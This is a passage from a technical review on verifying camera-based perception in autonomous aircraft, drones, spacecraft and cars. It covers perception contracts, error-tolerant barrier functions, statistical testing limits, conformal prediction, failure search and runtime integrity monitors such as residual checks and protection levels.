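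Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, learned such a contract for a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 km away. The aircraft locates itself from points that a network finds on the runway. The researchers ran this system on about 40,000 random combinations of position, brightness and sun angle. They used one regression to find the centre of *M*(*x*) and a second to find a radius large enough for *M*(*x*) to contain a chosen share of the outputs.

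They then calculated the aircraft's reachable set under the contract. Whenever part of this set left the permitted approach corridor, they divided the starting positions into smaller groups, removed the lighting conditions that caused the largest errors, and learned a new contract. After 12 rounds, the reachable set stayed inside the corridor. Some of the removed conditions were unexpected. When the sun was at an angle of 14–23° to the runway, the system failed in normal light because glare washed out the runway, but worked in dim light because the sun made up for the darkness.

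Li and colleagues also applied the method to a drone that flies through a series of gates, in a simulator reconstructed from images of their laboratory. They varied the fog and brightness in the simulator.

| System | Sampled outputs within the contract | Safe flights in the proved conditions | Unsafe flights in the removed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft | 92.4% | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
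| Racing drone | 72.4% | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The last column suggests that the method removes conditions that are dangerous. But 7.6% and 27.6% of the sampled outputs lie outside the two contracts, so neither contract meets the conformance condition and the proof does not strictly apply to either system. In the 30 safe landings, 1.4% of the outputs broke the contract, or about 14 per landing. One landing left the calculated reachable set, though not the corridor. These landings were safe because the corridor had room to spare, which the proof does not account for. Thirty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

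Li and colleagues also point out that the contract holds only if flight conditions are distributed like those they sampled. A contract learned by varying brightness and sun angle gives no limit on perception error when the lens is dirty or the runway is unfamiliar.

### Acting on the worst state that fits

In flight, a vehicle has the network's output but not its own true state, so it must use the contract in reverse to find which true states could have produced that output. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses this method to land a quadcopter on a pad. The reversed contract gives an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that should contain the pad. The quadcopter flies only as far as the ellipsoid's surface, then measures again. The experiments used ten random pad positions. In one case the first measurement was poor, and the quadcopter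 took a second, more accurate one before landing.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. The software finds the possible true states that fit the camera's estimate, picks the riskiest, and passes it to the controller. If the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead is 20 m and the true distance could be anywhere from 14 to 23 m, the controller uses 14 m.

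The researchers learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, recorded in 20 kinds of weather. They then tested 54 scenarios: three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe (73%), and in these the car took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

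Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the true state lay outside the calculated set, which contained it 91.2% of the time on test data. But their results also differ greatly between the three steering controllers, although all of them used the same perception and correction.

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
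| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Violating the contract therefore seems more harmful with some controllers than with others, so the conformance rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

The method also assumes that a command that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all less risky ones. This is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes early enough for an obstacle at 14 m also stops before one at 23 m. It is not reasonable for steering when the car could be near either edge of its lane, because steering away from the left edge is dangerous if the car is actually near the right edge.

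### Barrier functions that allow for error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build the error limit into the controller. A control barrier function *h* is a quantity that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary of the safe region. The controller may choose only commands that satisfy

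d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant in the simplest case. The vehicle can then approach the boundary only at a speed that falls to zero as it gets there. For a drone flying towards a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall, and the condition becomes a speed limit of *αh*. With *α* = 1 per second, the drone may fly at 2 m/s when it is 2 m away and at 0.5 m/s when it is half a metre away.

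If the camera always overestimates the distance by 0.2 m, the drone may still be flying at 0.2 m/s when it touches the wall. The measurement-robust version lowers the speed limit to *α*(*ĥ* − *ε*), where *ĥ* is the measured distance and *ε* is the largest possible error, so the limit is never more than the true distance allows. In more complicated systems, the condition also includes a penalty that grows with the size of the command, because a wrong estimate can make the effect of a large command harder to predict. Software then picks the permitted command closest to the ordinary controller's command.

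Dean and colleagues tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They first shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2 (about 11° if the angle is in radians). The Segway left its safe region with the ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with the robust one. The same happened when a statistical model trained on 800 examples estimated the Segway's position and tilt from camera images. In the camera run with the robust function, the largest error was 0.201, slightly more than the assumed 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

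The tolerable error varies from state to state, and Dean and colleagues use this to decide where to collect training data. They assume that the error at a state is at most

*Lγ* + *σ*/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training examples within a distance *γ* of that state, and *L* and *σ* are constants. If *Lγ* = 0.05 and *σ* = 0.6, an error limit of 0.2 takes 16 nearby examples, and a limit of 0.1 takes 144. They derive this formula only for certain simpler statistical models, so it may not hold for a neural network. The theory also assumes that each state always produces the same image, which rules out changes in light or weather. And if the error limit is too large, no command may satisfy the condition. The software then relaxes it, and the guarantee is lost.

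### Counting errors instead of limiting them

When a network's errors are too large to set a useful limit on them, engineers can still calculate the probability of an accident. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for an experimental taxiing system that uses Boeing's TaxiNet network. The researchers divided the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and its heading into three bands of about 23°. For each true band, they counted how often the network reported each possible band on labelled images. These counts give the probability of each output, and therefore of each steering command and each next state. Repeating the calculation for each time step gives the probability that the aircraft gets more than 8 m from the centre line or more than 35° off course.

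The counts for bright and dark images are separate because the network reported the right heading band for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The table shows the results for 40 steps. With at least 90% probability, the aircraft starts near the centre line and heading roughly straight. Otherwise, it starts in the worst possible state.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
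|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

Pooling the images gives an error rate that is ten times too high for bright conditions and little more than half the true rate for dark ones. A reader could not tell from the pooled rate that the system is usable in bright conditions but unusable in dark ones.

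The order of conditions is often unknown in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a set of starting probabilities that every scenario preserves and from which each scenario fails with a probability of at most *ε*. After *k* scenarios in any order, the total probability of failure is then at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

The researchers found *ε* = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark stretches. This gives a bound of 84% after five stretches, which is valid but too loose to be of much use. In a second study, of a simulated race car that uses a laser scanner, *ε* was 0.13 for tracks made of right turns and straights, and 0.74 once left turns were allowed, so the designers can see where to improve the car. The researchers caution against taking the absolute probabilities at face value, because the models are so coarse.

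### When errors exceed the limit or persist

A worst-case limit covers persistent errors because it allows the worst error at every step. In the line-following example with *K* = 0.5, a constant error of 0.4 m leaves the vehicle 0.4 m off its path. If the error has the same size but changes sign at every step, the deviation settles at 0.13 m.

Whether a perception error beyond the limit causes an accident depends on how long the errors stay beyond it. Suppose the vehicle has settled within 0.4 m of its path, the edge of the path is 3 m away, and the network makes a single error of 4 m. The deviation rises to at most 2.2 m, then falls to at most 1.3 m at the next step. With two such errors in a row, it can reach 3.1 m, which takes the vehicle off the path. This dependence on duration may help explain why the simulated aircraft landed safely despite about 14 violations per landing.

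Persistent errors also make calculated probabilities unreliable. Watson and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong output depends only on the current state and lighting, not on whether the previous output was wrong. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of images, and five wrong outputs in a row cause an accident. If the errors are independent, the probability that a given five consecutive outputs are all wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, for example because the same glare is still in view, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 15.

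The taxiing data include a fault that could persist in this way. In dark images where the aircraft was near the centre line and pointing roughly straight ahead, the network reported its state correctly 499 times, but 621 times it reported that the aircraft was turned to the same side. In bright light, the counts were 964 and 44. These counts measure how common the error is, but not how long it lasts. To set a limit on an error's duration as well as its size, engineers need continuous recordings of whole runs, with the true position known throughout. Separate images, like the 40,000 in the landing study, don't show which errors would have followed one another.

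## How much can testing establish?

A proof that rests on a limit on perception error is only as good as the evidence that the network stays within that limit, and most of this evidence comes from tests. If a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, engineers need enough failure-free trials that

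(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

For *p* = 0.001 and *C* = 99%, *n* is 4,603. A system that fails at least once in 1,000 trials on average would pass this test at most 1% of the time.

| Claim | Confidence | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% per trial | 95% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.1% per trial | 99% | 4,603 |
| Below 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per landing approach | 95% | 8.6 million approaches |
| Below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 95% | 3 billion hours |

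The third row uses the limit for dangerously wrong positions that Thys and colleagues derived for airliners. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives real examples of the other two targets: 0.001 per demand for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft flight control.

A simulator can run 4,603 trials, but 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock would take about 340 years to log three billion hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. Redundancy doesn't remove the problem. Two systems that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, but only if their failures are independent, and two vision networks exposed to the same glare may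 well fail together.

A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure probability is 0.05%, half the permitted value, it has only a 10% chance of completing 4,603 trials without a failure. One failure raises the required number of trials to about 6,600. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets the number of test cases to limit both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

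### Video frames are not separate trials

A camera recording 30 images a second produces 4,603 images in about two and a half minutes. Consecutive images show almost the same scene in the same light, so they do not count as 4,603 independent trials. If the view changes substantially only every ten seconds, the recording contains about 15 separate cases. If the network succeeds on all 15, we can claim with 99% confidence only that its failure probability is below about 26%.

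Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a neural network's required performance from a safety target, using a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while they taxi. The software processes 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them. The safety assessment allows the software to miss a sign with a probability of about 2 in 10,000. Suppose the software requires detections in at least 6 of the 12 images. If the network's misses were independent, it could overlook the sign in 12% of images and still meet the target. If glare made it miss the sign in either all 12 images or none, it could overlook the sign in only 0.02% of images, a requirement 600 times as strict.

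The calculation also assumes that the failure probability stays constant. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption. Retraining a network changes its weights, so failure-free hours with the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. Suppose a network has estimated the distance to a runway in nine images, with errors of 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 14, 19 and 32 m. For a probability of 80%, engineers add one to the number of images and multiply the result by 0.8, which gives 8, so they take the eighth-smallest error, 19 m. For each new image, the system then reports its estimate plus or minus 19 m.

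If nine errors have been measured, a tenth from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest of the nine. This argument requires no knowledge of how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

For 90% coverage, the range widens to 32 m. For 95%, the rule uses the tenth-smallest error, but there are only nine, so no finite range is possible. Coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999 calibration images, and an error probability of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ requires almost three million. Conformal prediction needs no model of the errors, but it still needs more calibration images to guarantee a lower error probability.

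The stated coverage is also an average. If 90% of images are clear, the rest are foggy, and the range contains the true value in 95% of the clear ones, coverage in fog can be as low as 45% while overall coverage is still 90%.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two networks that draw a box around a runway. A later step crops the image to this box and locates the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off a corner can cause an error in the position estimate. The networks scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure, which rewards overlap with the true box. Their scores fell to about 1% when the researchers also required the box to contain the whole runway.

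They then calibrated a margin for each of the four sides, aiming for boxes that contained the whole runway in 70% of cases. This moved the sides outwards by 7 to 12 pixels on average. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, so about one in four still cut off part of it. Coverage exceeded the target because the method splits the permitted 30% error equally among the sides, which makes the margins wider than necessary when several sides tend to be wrong in the same image.

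Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, used a calibrated range in a closed-loop simulation in which an aircraft has to guide its probe into a basket trailing behind a tanker. They collected 481 errors from seven flights, keeping a random tenth of the samples to reduce the dependence between neighbouring ones. On another flight, the 90% range contained the true position in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%. The samples from that single flight are not independent, as the researchers acknowledge, so coverage on the next flight could be quite different.

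The controller used the range, 12 cm sideways and 9 cm vertically, to aim closer to the middle of the basket. This raised the number of well-centred contacts from 34 to 38 out of 50. A separate margin for the aircraft's and basket's movements raised it to 43 alone, and to 45 when combined with the range.

### When the new images differ

The ranking argument fails if new images come from a different source than the calibration images. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured the extent of this failure for a network that finds 11 points on a satellite. Labelled photographs from orbit are rarely available, so they calibrated on computer-generated images and tested the result on photographs of a physical model in a laboratory.

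Each calibration image's score is the largest product of pixel error and network confidence among its points, so an error counts more when the network is confident. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold *τ*, and each point in a new image gets a circle of radius *τ* divided by its confidence. With *τ* = 8 pixels, the radius is 10 pixels at a confidence of 0.8 and 20 pixels at 0.4. The system then considers every position and orientation of the satellite that puts all 11 points inside their circles.

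If no pose fits, the system can detect the failure. A silent failure occurs when some poses fit but the true one is not among them. The table gives results for soft light, like sunlight reflected from Earth, and for a harsh lamp that imitates direct sun.

| Target | Calibration images | Coverage, soft light | Silent failures | Coverage, harsh light | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Synthetic | 80.4% | 8.0% | 66.0% | 18.1% |
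| 90% | Altered to look real | 93.6% | 2.9% | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| 70% | Synthetic | 10.4% | 43.5% | 1.5% | 26.0% |
| 70% | Altered to look real | 92.1% | 1.3% | 87.9% | 3.1% |

With a target of 95%, calibration on synthetic images happened to work, covering almost 97% of the photographs in both kinds of light. A team that checked only this target would have wrongly concluded that the synthetic images were good enough.

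For the rows marked "altered to look real", Chenni and colleagues used a second network to make the synthetic images look like the laboratory photographs. The satellite's pose stays the same, so the original labels remain valid. This restored coverage but made the result less precise. In two example images with a 90% target, the typical circle grew from about 11 pixels in radius to between 86 and 111. Training the second network also used unlabelled photographs from the same laboratory as the test images, which a team preparing for orbit would not have. Chenni and colleagues state that the restored coverage is a measured result and not a guarantee, because the remaining mismatch cannot be calculated without labelled real images.

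### Choosing the test images

Test images should represent the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a runway detector, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives ranges for six quantities, including a distance of about 150 m to 5.6 km, a descent angle of 2.2° to 3.8°, and a roll of up to 10° either way. Ten values of each quantity give a million combinations, not counting changes in light, weather or runway.

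Covering the ranges evenly still gives the wrong failure rate if some conditions are more common than others. Suppose a network fails on 20% of images with glare and 0.1% of the rest. If 1% of the test images have glare, the measured failure rate is 0.3%. If 10% of real images have glare, the true rate is 2.1%, seven times as high. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* therefore describes the domain as a probability distribution and draws test cases from it. This corrects the failure rate for conditions that engineers thought of and whose frequency they know.

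Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that such corrections can never be sufficient. People collect images where it is convenient, in good light, or from search engines, and balancing a few known factors leaves the others uncontrolled. As evidence, they cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even when researchers had built those sets by the same procedure as the originals.

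Goldman and Tsotsos also stress that any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of all possible images. This argument is weaker, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. The difficulty is getting a random sample. They allow that this is sometimes possible, for example by collecting every X-ray a hospital takes in a year. An airline could likewise record every approach to its airports for a year, though the recordings would provide little information about an airport it had never used.

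A dataset can contain many images but cover few places. Voigt and Surmann (2026), in *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs*, trained a network to steer a small rescue drone towards open space. They generated 181,090 views from about two hours of video, filmed in only ten settings, such as a mine and a fire-training site. They did not have access to real disaster sites. On held-out images, the steering direction was wrong by 10° on average, and a flight test then revealed failures caused by reflections and glare.

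Simulation can supply conditions that are rare or dangerous in reality, with the true position known exactly, but it also differs from the real world. Comparing a simulator with photographs of a laboratory model, as in the satellite study, measures part of this difference. Space may add effects that neither the simulator nor the laboratory reproduces.

### Searching for failures

A random test rarely finds a rare failure. If one input in 10,000 causes a failure, 10,000 random tests have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. Engineers can instead search for failures deliberately.

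*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) applies reachability analysis to TaxiNet, the network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the runway's centre line. Simulating a run from each of a million starting states would have taken about 70 days, because a flight simulator has to draw a new image at every step. The paper's method took about 15 hours.

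It gives each state a value *V*, the smallest distance to the runway's edge that the aircraft will have during the next ten seconds. A negative value means that the aircraft leaves the runway. In simplified form,

*V*(now) = the smaller of the current distance to the edge and *V*(next state)

Suppose the aircraft is 4 m from the edge, and the network's steering command for the image taken there moves the aircraft to a state with a value of −1 m. The current state then also has a value of −1 m, so it is unsafe. Each state needs only one image, because the next state's value already accounts for everything that happens later.

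*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), an earlier version of the work, calculated such values on a grid, which grows rapidly with each added condition. Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained a neural network to approximate the values for three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. This makes the search faster but gives up the guarantee, because the approximation may label an unsafe state as safe.

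In the morning, TaxiNet misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting state. Elsewhere on the runway, the aircraft went off only at night, when the centre line was invisible. Sorting the test set into "easy" daylight and "hard" darkness would have directed engineers only to the second problem.

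The search also showed that large errors on single images do not reliably indicate danger. The aircraft recovered from some states in which TaxiNet's estimates were far off. In other cases, the first errors were small but led the aircraft into views where the estimates became worse. Retraining the network on the failures reduced the set of unsafe states by 20%, though some previously safe states became unsafe.

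*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) emphasises that a search does not measure how often failures happen. If 5% of the searched states are unsafe, the failure rate could be 1 in 10,000 because aircraft seldom enter the unsafe states, or far above 5% because they often do. A search in a simulator can also find only failures that the simulator reproduces. For example, if the simulated runway lacks a marking that misleads the network, the search would miss that failure, which would first appear when the aircraft taxis on a real runway.

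### Testing with the real processor and camera

Engineers usually replace simulated parts with real ones in stages. They first run the network on the processor that will fly, using stored or computer-generated images. This reveals delays, heating and competition for memory. Wickramasuriya and colleagues ran this kind of test in flight, giving a drone generated views of a ship. The drone carried a camera but did not use it, so the test left out blur, exposure and dirt on the lens. To include these, engineers point the real camera at a screen or a physical model, often moved by a robotic arm, and finally fly the vehicle outdoors.

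AIVIONIC, a project funded by the European Space Agency, took a spacecraft navigation system through the early stages. Hinz, Parreira and colleagues (2023) describe two tasks in *AIVIONIC*. In the first, a lander descends towards the Moon's south pole from an altitude of 100 km to 3 km, using a network that detects craters. At high altitude, software matches the craters to a map to find the lander's absolute position, and lower down it tracks them from image to image. In the second, a spacecraft approaches the dead satellite Envisat from 50 m away to 0.5 m, using networks that find known points on it.

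The team trained the networks on synthetic images and used laboratory images to check them and test the system. They then converted the networks to run on Myriad chips, low-power vision processors, one version of which has flown in space. The outputs on the chips agreed well with those on a PC. The time from image to position estimate stayed below the limits of 1 s for landing and 0.8 s for the satellite approach.

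These landing results come from Monte Carlo campaigns, which tested accuracy by repeating a simulation many times with random variations in its conditions.

| Phase | Strictest horizontal limit | Runs that exceeded a horizontal limit at least once | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching craters to a map | 60 m, at 10 km altitude | 15% | None reported |
| Tracking craters between images | 30 m, at 3 km altitude | 15% | 5% |

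Hinz and colleagues call the failures a few outliers. That is fair for the map-matching phase, where the runs that exceeded the limit did so only about 3% of the time. A divergence rate of 5% is more serious, because it is 50 times the 0.1% in the first row of the sample-size table and a lander that loses its position at low altitude has little time to recover it. In the satellite approach, the orientation error stayed well within its 5° limit, but the position error met its 25 cm limit only towards the end.

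The team tested the complete landing system on the target hardware. For the satellite approach, they tested only separate parts on the chips and tested the complete system as a prototype. They say the next step is a closed-loop laboratory test with a camera and robotic arm, followed by flights on a helicopter or drone.

### What device tests and proofs each reveal

Testing the finished device can expose faults that a proof about the network's formulas does not cover, such as a network that works on batches of ten images but fails on single images, a chip that slows down as it warms up, or incorrect camera timestamps.

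A proof covers inputs that a test is unlikely to include. If one in a million images in a specified set makes the network fail, 4,603 random tests have less than a 0.5% chance of finding such an image, while a complete verifier would eventually find one.

Combining proof with testing can make the testing more manageable. In the line-following example, a proof showed that one perception error of 4 m was harmless but two in a row could take the vehicle off its path. Testers can then count consecutive pairs of large errors instead of waiting for accidents. Each trial still has to be a whole flight rather than a single image. After 4,603 independent flights without such a pair, testers could claim with 99% confidence that one occurs on fewer than one flight in 1,000. That would be useful evidence for a small drone over an empty field, but the limit for an airliner's landing approach is almost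 3,000 times stricter.

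## How can a vehicle detect in flight that its perception is wrong?

Tests before flight cannot cover every view a camera will encounter, so a vehicle also needs a runtime monitor. The monitor cannot measure the perception error, because that would require the true position. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusual image, a large uncertainty estimate or a conflict with another measurement. With any of these signs, the monitor can miss errors or raise false alarms.

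### Unfamiliar images

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) states that any performance guarantee requires checking that the input matches the conditions identified during development.

A very simple monitor could check brightness. If the training images have an average brightness of 120 grey levels with a standard deviation of 15, an image with a brightness of 60 is four standard deviations below the average, so the monitor flags it. More capable monitors compare the values inside the network for a new image with those that the training images produce.

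A network can misread an image that looks familiar. TaxiNet, for example, mistook a side marking for the runway's centre line in good morning light. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a method called SCOD on TaxiNet. For each image, SCOD calculates which of the network's weights the output is most sensitive to, and flags the image if this pattern of sensitivity has little in common with the patterns from training. SCOD's warnings matched the real failures better than those of two alternative methods, but it still missed many failures.

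### The network's own uncertainty

A monitor can also reject estimates whose predicted uncertainty is too large. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds these uncertainties to an already trained network that finds runway corners, without changing the network's outputs or slowing it down much. However, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that a network can be badly wrong on unfamiliar images and still output a small uncertainty.

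A monitor that relies on disagreement between several networks to detect errors can also be wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights. All five agreed on a wrong answer in some dangerous states, and they disagreed in some harmless ones, which would have caused false alarms.

### Comparing the camera with other sensors

A Kalman filter can reject a camera measurement that is too far from its inertial prediction. In the earlier example, the filter predicted 100 m, give or take 3 m, and the camera wrongly reported 110 m, give or take 1 m. The difference should have a standard deviation of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 m, so 10 m is about 3.2 standard deviations. A filter that rejects anything beyond three standard deviations would discard this measurement, but one with a limit of five would accept it.

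Comparing each camera measurement with the filter's prediction misses errors that grow slowly. If the camera's error increases by 0.1 m per image and the filter corrects 90% of each difference, every measurement is only about 0.11 m from the prediction. After 100 images, the position is about 10 m off and the filter hasn't rejected any measurements. The check also weakens when the camera has been unusable for a while. Once the inertial estimate has a standard deviation of 18 m, a limit of three standard deviations accepts errors of up to 54 m.

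Other checks use knowledge of the task. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes monitors that check whether a detected object has a plausible position and shape, or whether it suddenly appears from one image to the next. These rules need little computation, but engineers have to write new ones for each application.

### A residual check with numbers

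Satellite navigation receivers have long used a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position. If it picks up a fifth and no single position fits all five signals, at least one signal is faulty.

Valentin and colleagues adapted RAIM to runway corners. Their software projects the runway back into the image from the calculated position. The remaining differences from the network's corners are the residuals. The software divides each residual *r* by its stated standard deviation *σ* and adds up the squares:

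*q* = Σ (*r*/*σ*)²

Suppose only an aircraft's sideways position is unknown, and three runway features each give an estimate of it with a standard deviation of 1 m. One estimate would be enough, so two are surplus. With two surplus measurements, ordinary noise pushes *q* above a threshold *t* with probability e^(−*t*/2), so a threshold of 23 causes a false alarm about once in 100,000 checks. Four runway corners also leave two surplus measurements, so the same threshold applies to them.

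The aircraft in the table is really 2 m from the centre line.

| Situation | Three estimates (m) | Average (m) | Residuals (m) | *q* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 | Accepted, correct |
| One feature wrong by 6 m | 2, 3, 7 | 4 | −2, −1, 3 | 14 | Accepted, 2 m off |
| One feature wrong by 9 m | 2, 3, 10 | 5 | −3, −2, 5 | 38 | Rejected |
| Parallel runway 200 m away | 202, 203, 201 | 202 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 | Accepted, 200 m off |

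The check catches a large error in one feature, but it cannot detect an error that shifts all three equally.

Valentin and colleagues tested their version on 1,261 runway images. In one example, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They added an error of this size to the results for every image, and the resulting values of *q* were clearly separate from those without the error. This test shows that the check detects one large, artificial fault, but it doesn't measure how many real faults the check would catch.

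The check also depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. Valentin and colleagues found that their network's standard deviations should be about 20% larger. Without this correction, *q* is 1.44 times too large on average, and the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 23 rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Standard deviations that are too large make *q* too small, which reduces false alarms but causes the check to miss more faults.

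### Protection levels and alert limits

An accepted position may still be wrong, as the second row of the table shows. Integrity monitoring therefore also calculates a protection level, a limit that the position error exceeds only with a stated small probability, even if the check has missed a fault. The vehicle compares this level with an alert limit, the largest error it can safely tolerate. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the system reports that it is unavailable, even if it has detected no fault.

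In the three-feature example, suppose each feature is faulty in 1 of 10,000 images and the permitted risk is 1 in 100,000, split equally between faults and ordinary noise. At least one feature is then faulty in about 3 of 10,000 images, so the check may miss at most 1.7% of these faults. The check misses an 8.4 m fault in one feature 1.7% of the time, and such a fault shifts the average by a third of that distance, or 2.8 m. Ordinary noise in the average adds 2.6 m, based on the other half of the permitted risk. The protection level is therefore about 5.4 m. The aircraft may use the position if its alert limit is 10 m, but not if it is 5 m.

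*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin et al., 2026) does this calculation for a simulated camera approaching a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long. With four corners and a pixel error of 1, the protection level along the runway exceeded 400 m at a distance of 1 km and 700 m at 2 km. The sideways and vertical levels were 24 to 52 m. When another sensor supplied the aircraft's orientation, which the calculation treats as exact, the levels at 2 km fell to below 140 m along the runway, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically.

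Using 20 points along the runway edges instead of four corners also lowered the level at 1 km, to about 32 m. Monitoring for two simultaneous faults takes at least five points, so four corners are too few. These results are for a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000, almost 30 times the limit for dangerously wrong positions on an airliner's approach.

### Why a camera is not like a set of satellites

RAIM works well for satellites partly because a typical fault, such as a jump in one satellite's clock, affects only one signal. In an image, a single cause can shift several points together. Glare can hide a whole edge of the runway, and a network that picks the wrong runway misplaces every corner. In the last row of the residual table, the position is 200 m off, but the calculated protection level would still be 5.4 m.

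Even occasional shared faults can add substantially to the risk. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently in 1 of 10,000 images, so two of the four fail together in about 6 of 100 million images. If just 1% of faults also affected a second corner, double faults would occur in about 4 of a million images. That is almost 70 times the rate for independent faults and 40% of the total permitted risk, but the four-corner calculation leaves double faults out. Extra points along the same edge may be exposed to the same glare, so they could improve safety less than the calculated protection level implies.

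Satellite engineers also have decades of fault records, whereas nobody has comparable records for runway cameras. Thys and colleagues assume that vision faults occur in 1.6 of every 10,000 approaches. They allow a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach for an undetected wrong position and assign 4 × 10⁻⁸ of this to ordinary noise. The remaining 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ would let the monitor miss one fault in 1,000. Their article prints this share as 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which does not add up to the total and would be ten times as strict. If vision faults are ten times as common as assumed, the monitor can miss only one in 10,000.

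### VAIPOSA

VAIPOSA, a project funded by the European Space Agency (ESA), built a monitor called a "safety cage" for a car that combines satellite positioning with neural visual mapping. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, describes the system and has been accepted for the SAFECOMP 2026 conference. A satellite receiver provides an absolute position once a second. Five times a second, a visual system finds points with SuperPoint or ALIKED, matches them with LightGlue, and calculates the car's movement. A Kalman filter combines the two results, using weights set by the safety cage.

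Some checks lead to an immediate change.

| Check | Time window | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite receiver's protection level is below a limit based on road width | 3 s | Block the satellite position |
| The camera images are bright enough | 3 s | Switch to a point detector better suited to the dark |
| Neither camera's image is frozen | 2 s | Block the visual result |
| Both cameras respond | 10 s | Block the visual result |

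If both sources fail, the safety cage sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller. The time windows reduce false alarms but delay detection. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 m in two seconds, during which two frozen cameras would make it appear to be standing still.

If a source passes these checks, the safety cage gives it a weight between 0 and 1. For the visual system, the cage compares the number of detected points, the time taken to find them and the reported uncertainty with their averages over the last ten steps. Each comparison gives a weight, and the cage uses the lowest of the three. The weight for the number of points falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the number drops from 75% to 25% of its recent average. For the satellite position, the weight is 0.5 when the protection level is 1.5 times its recent average.

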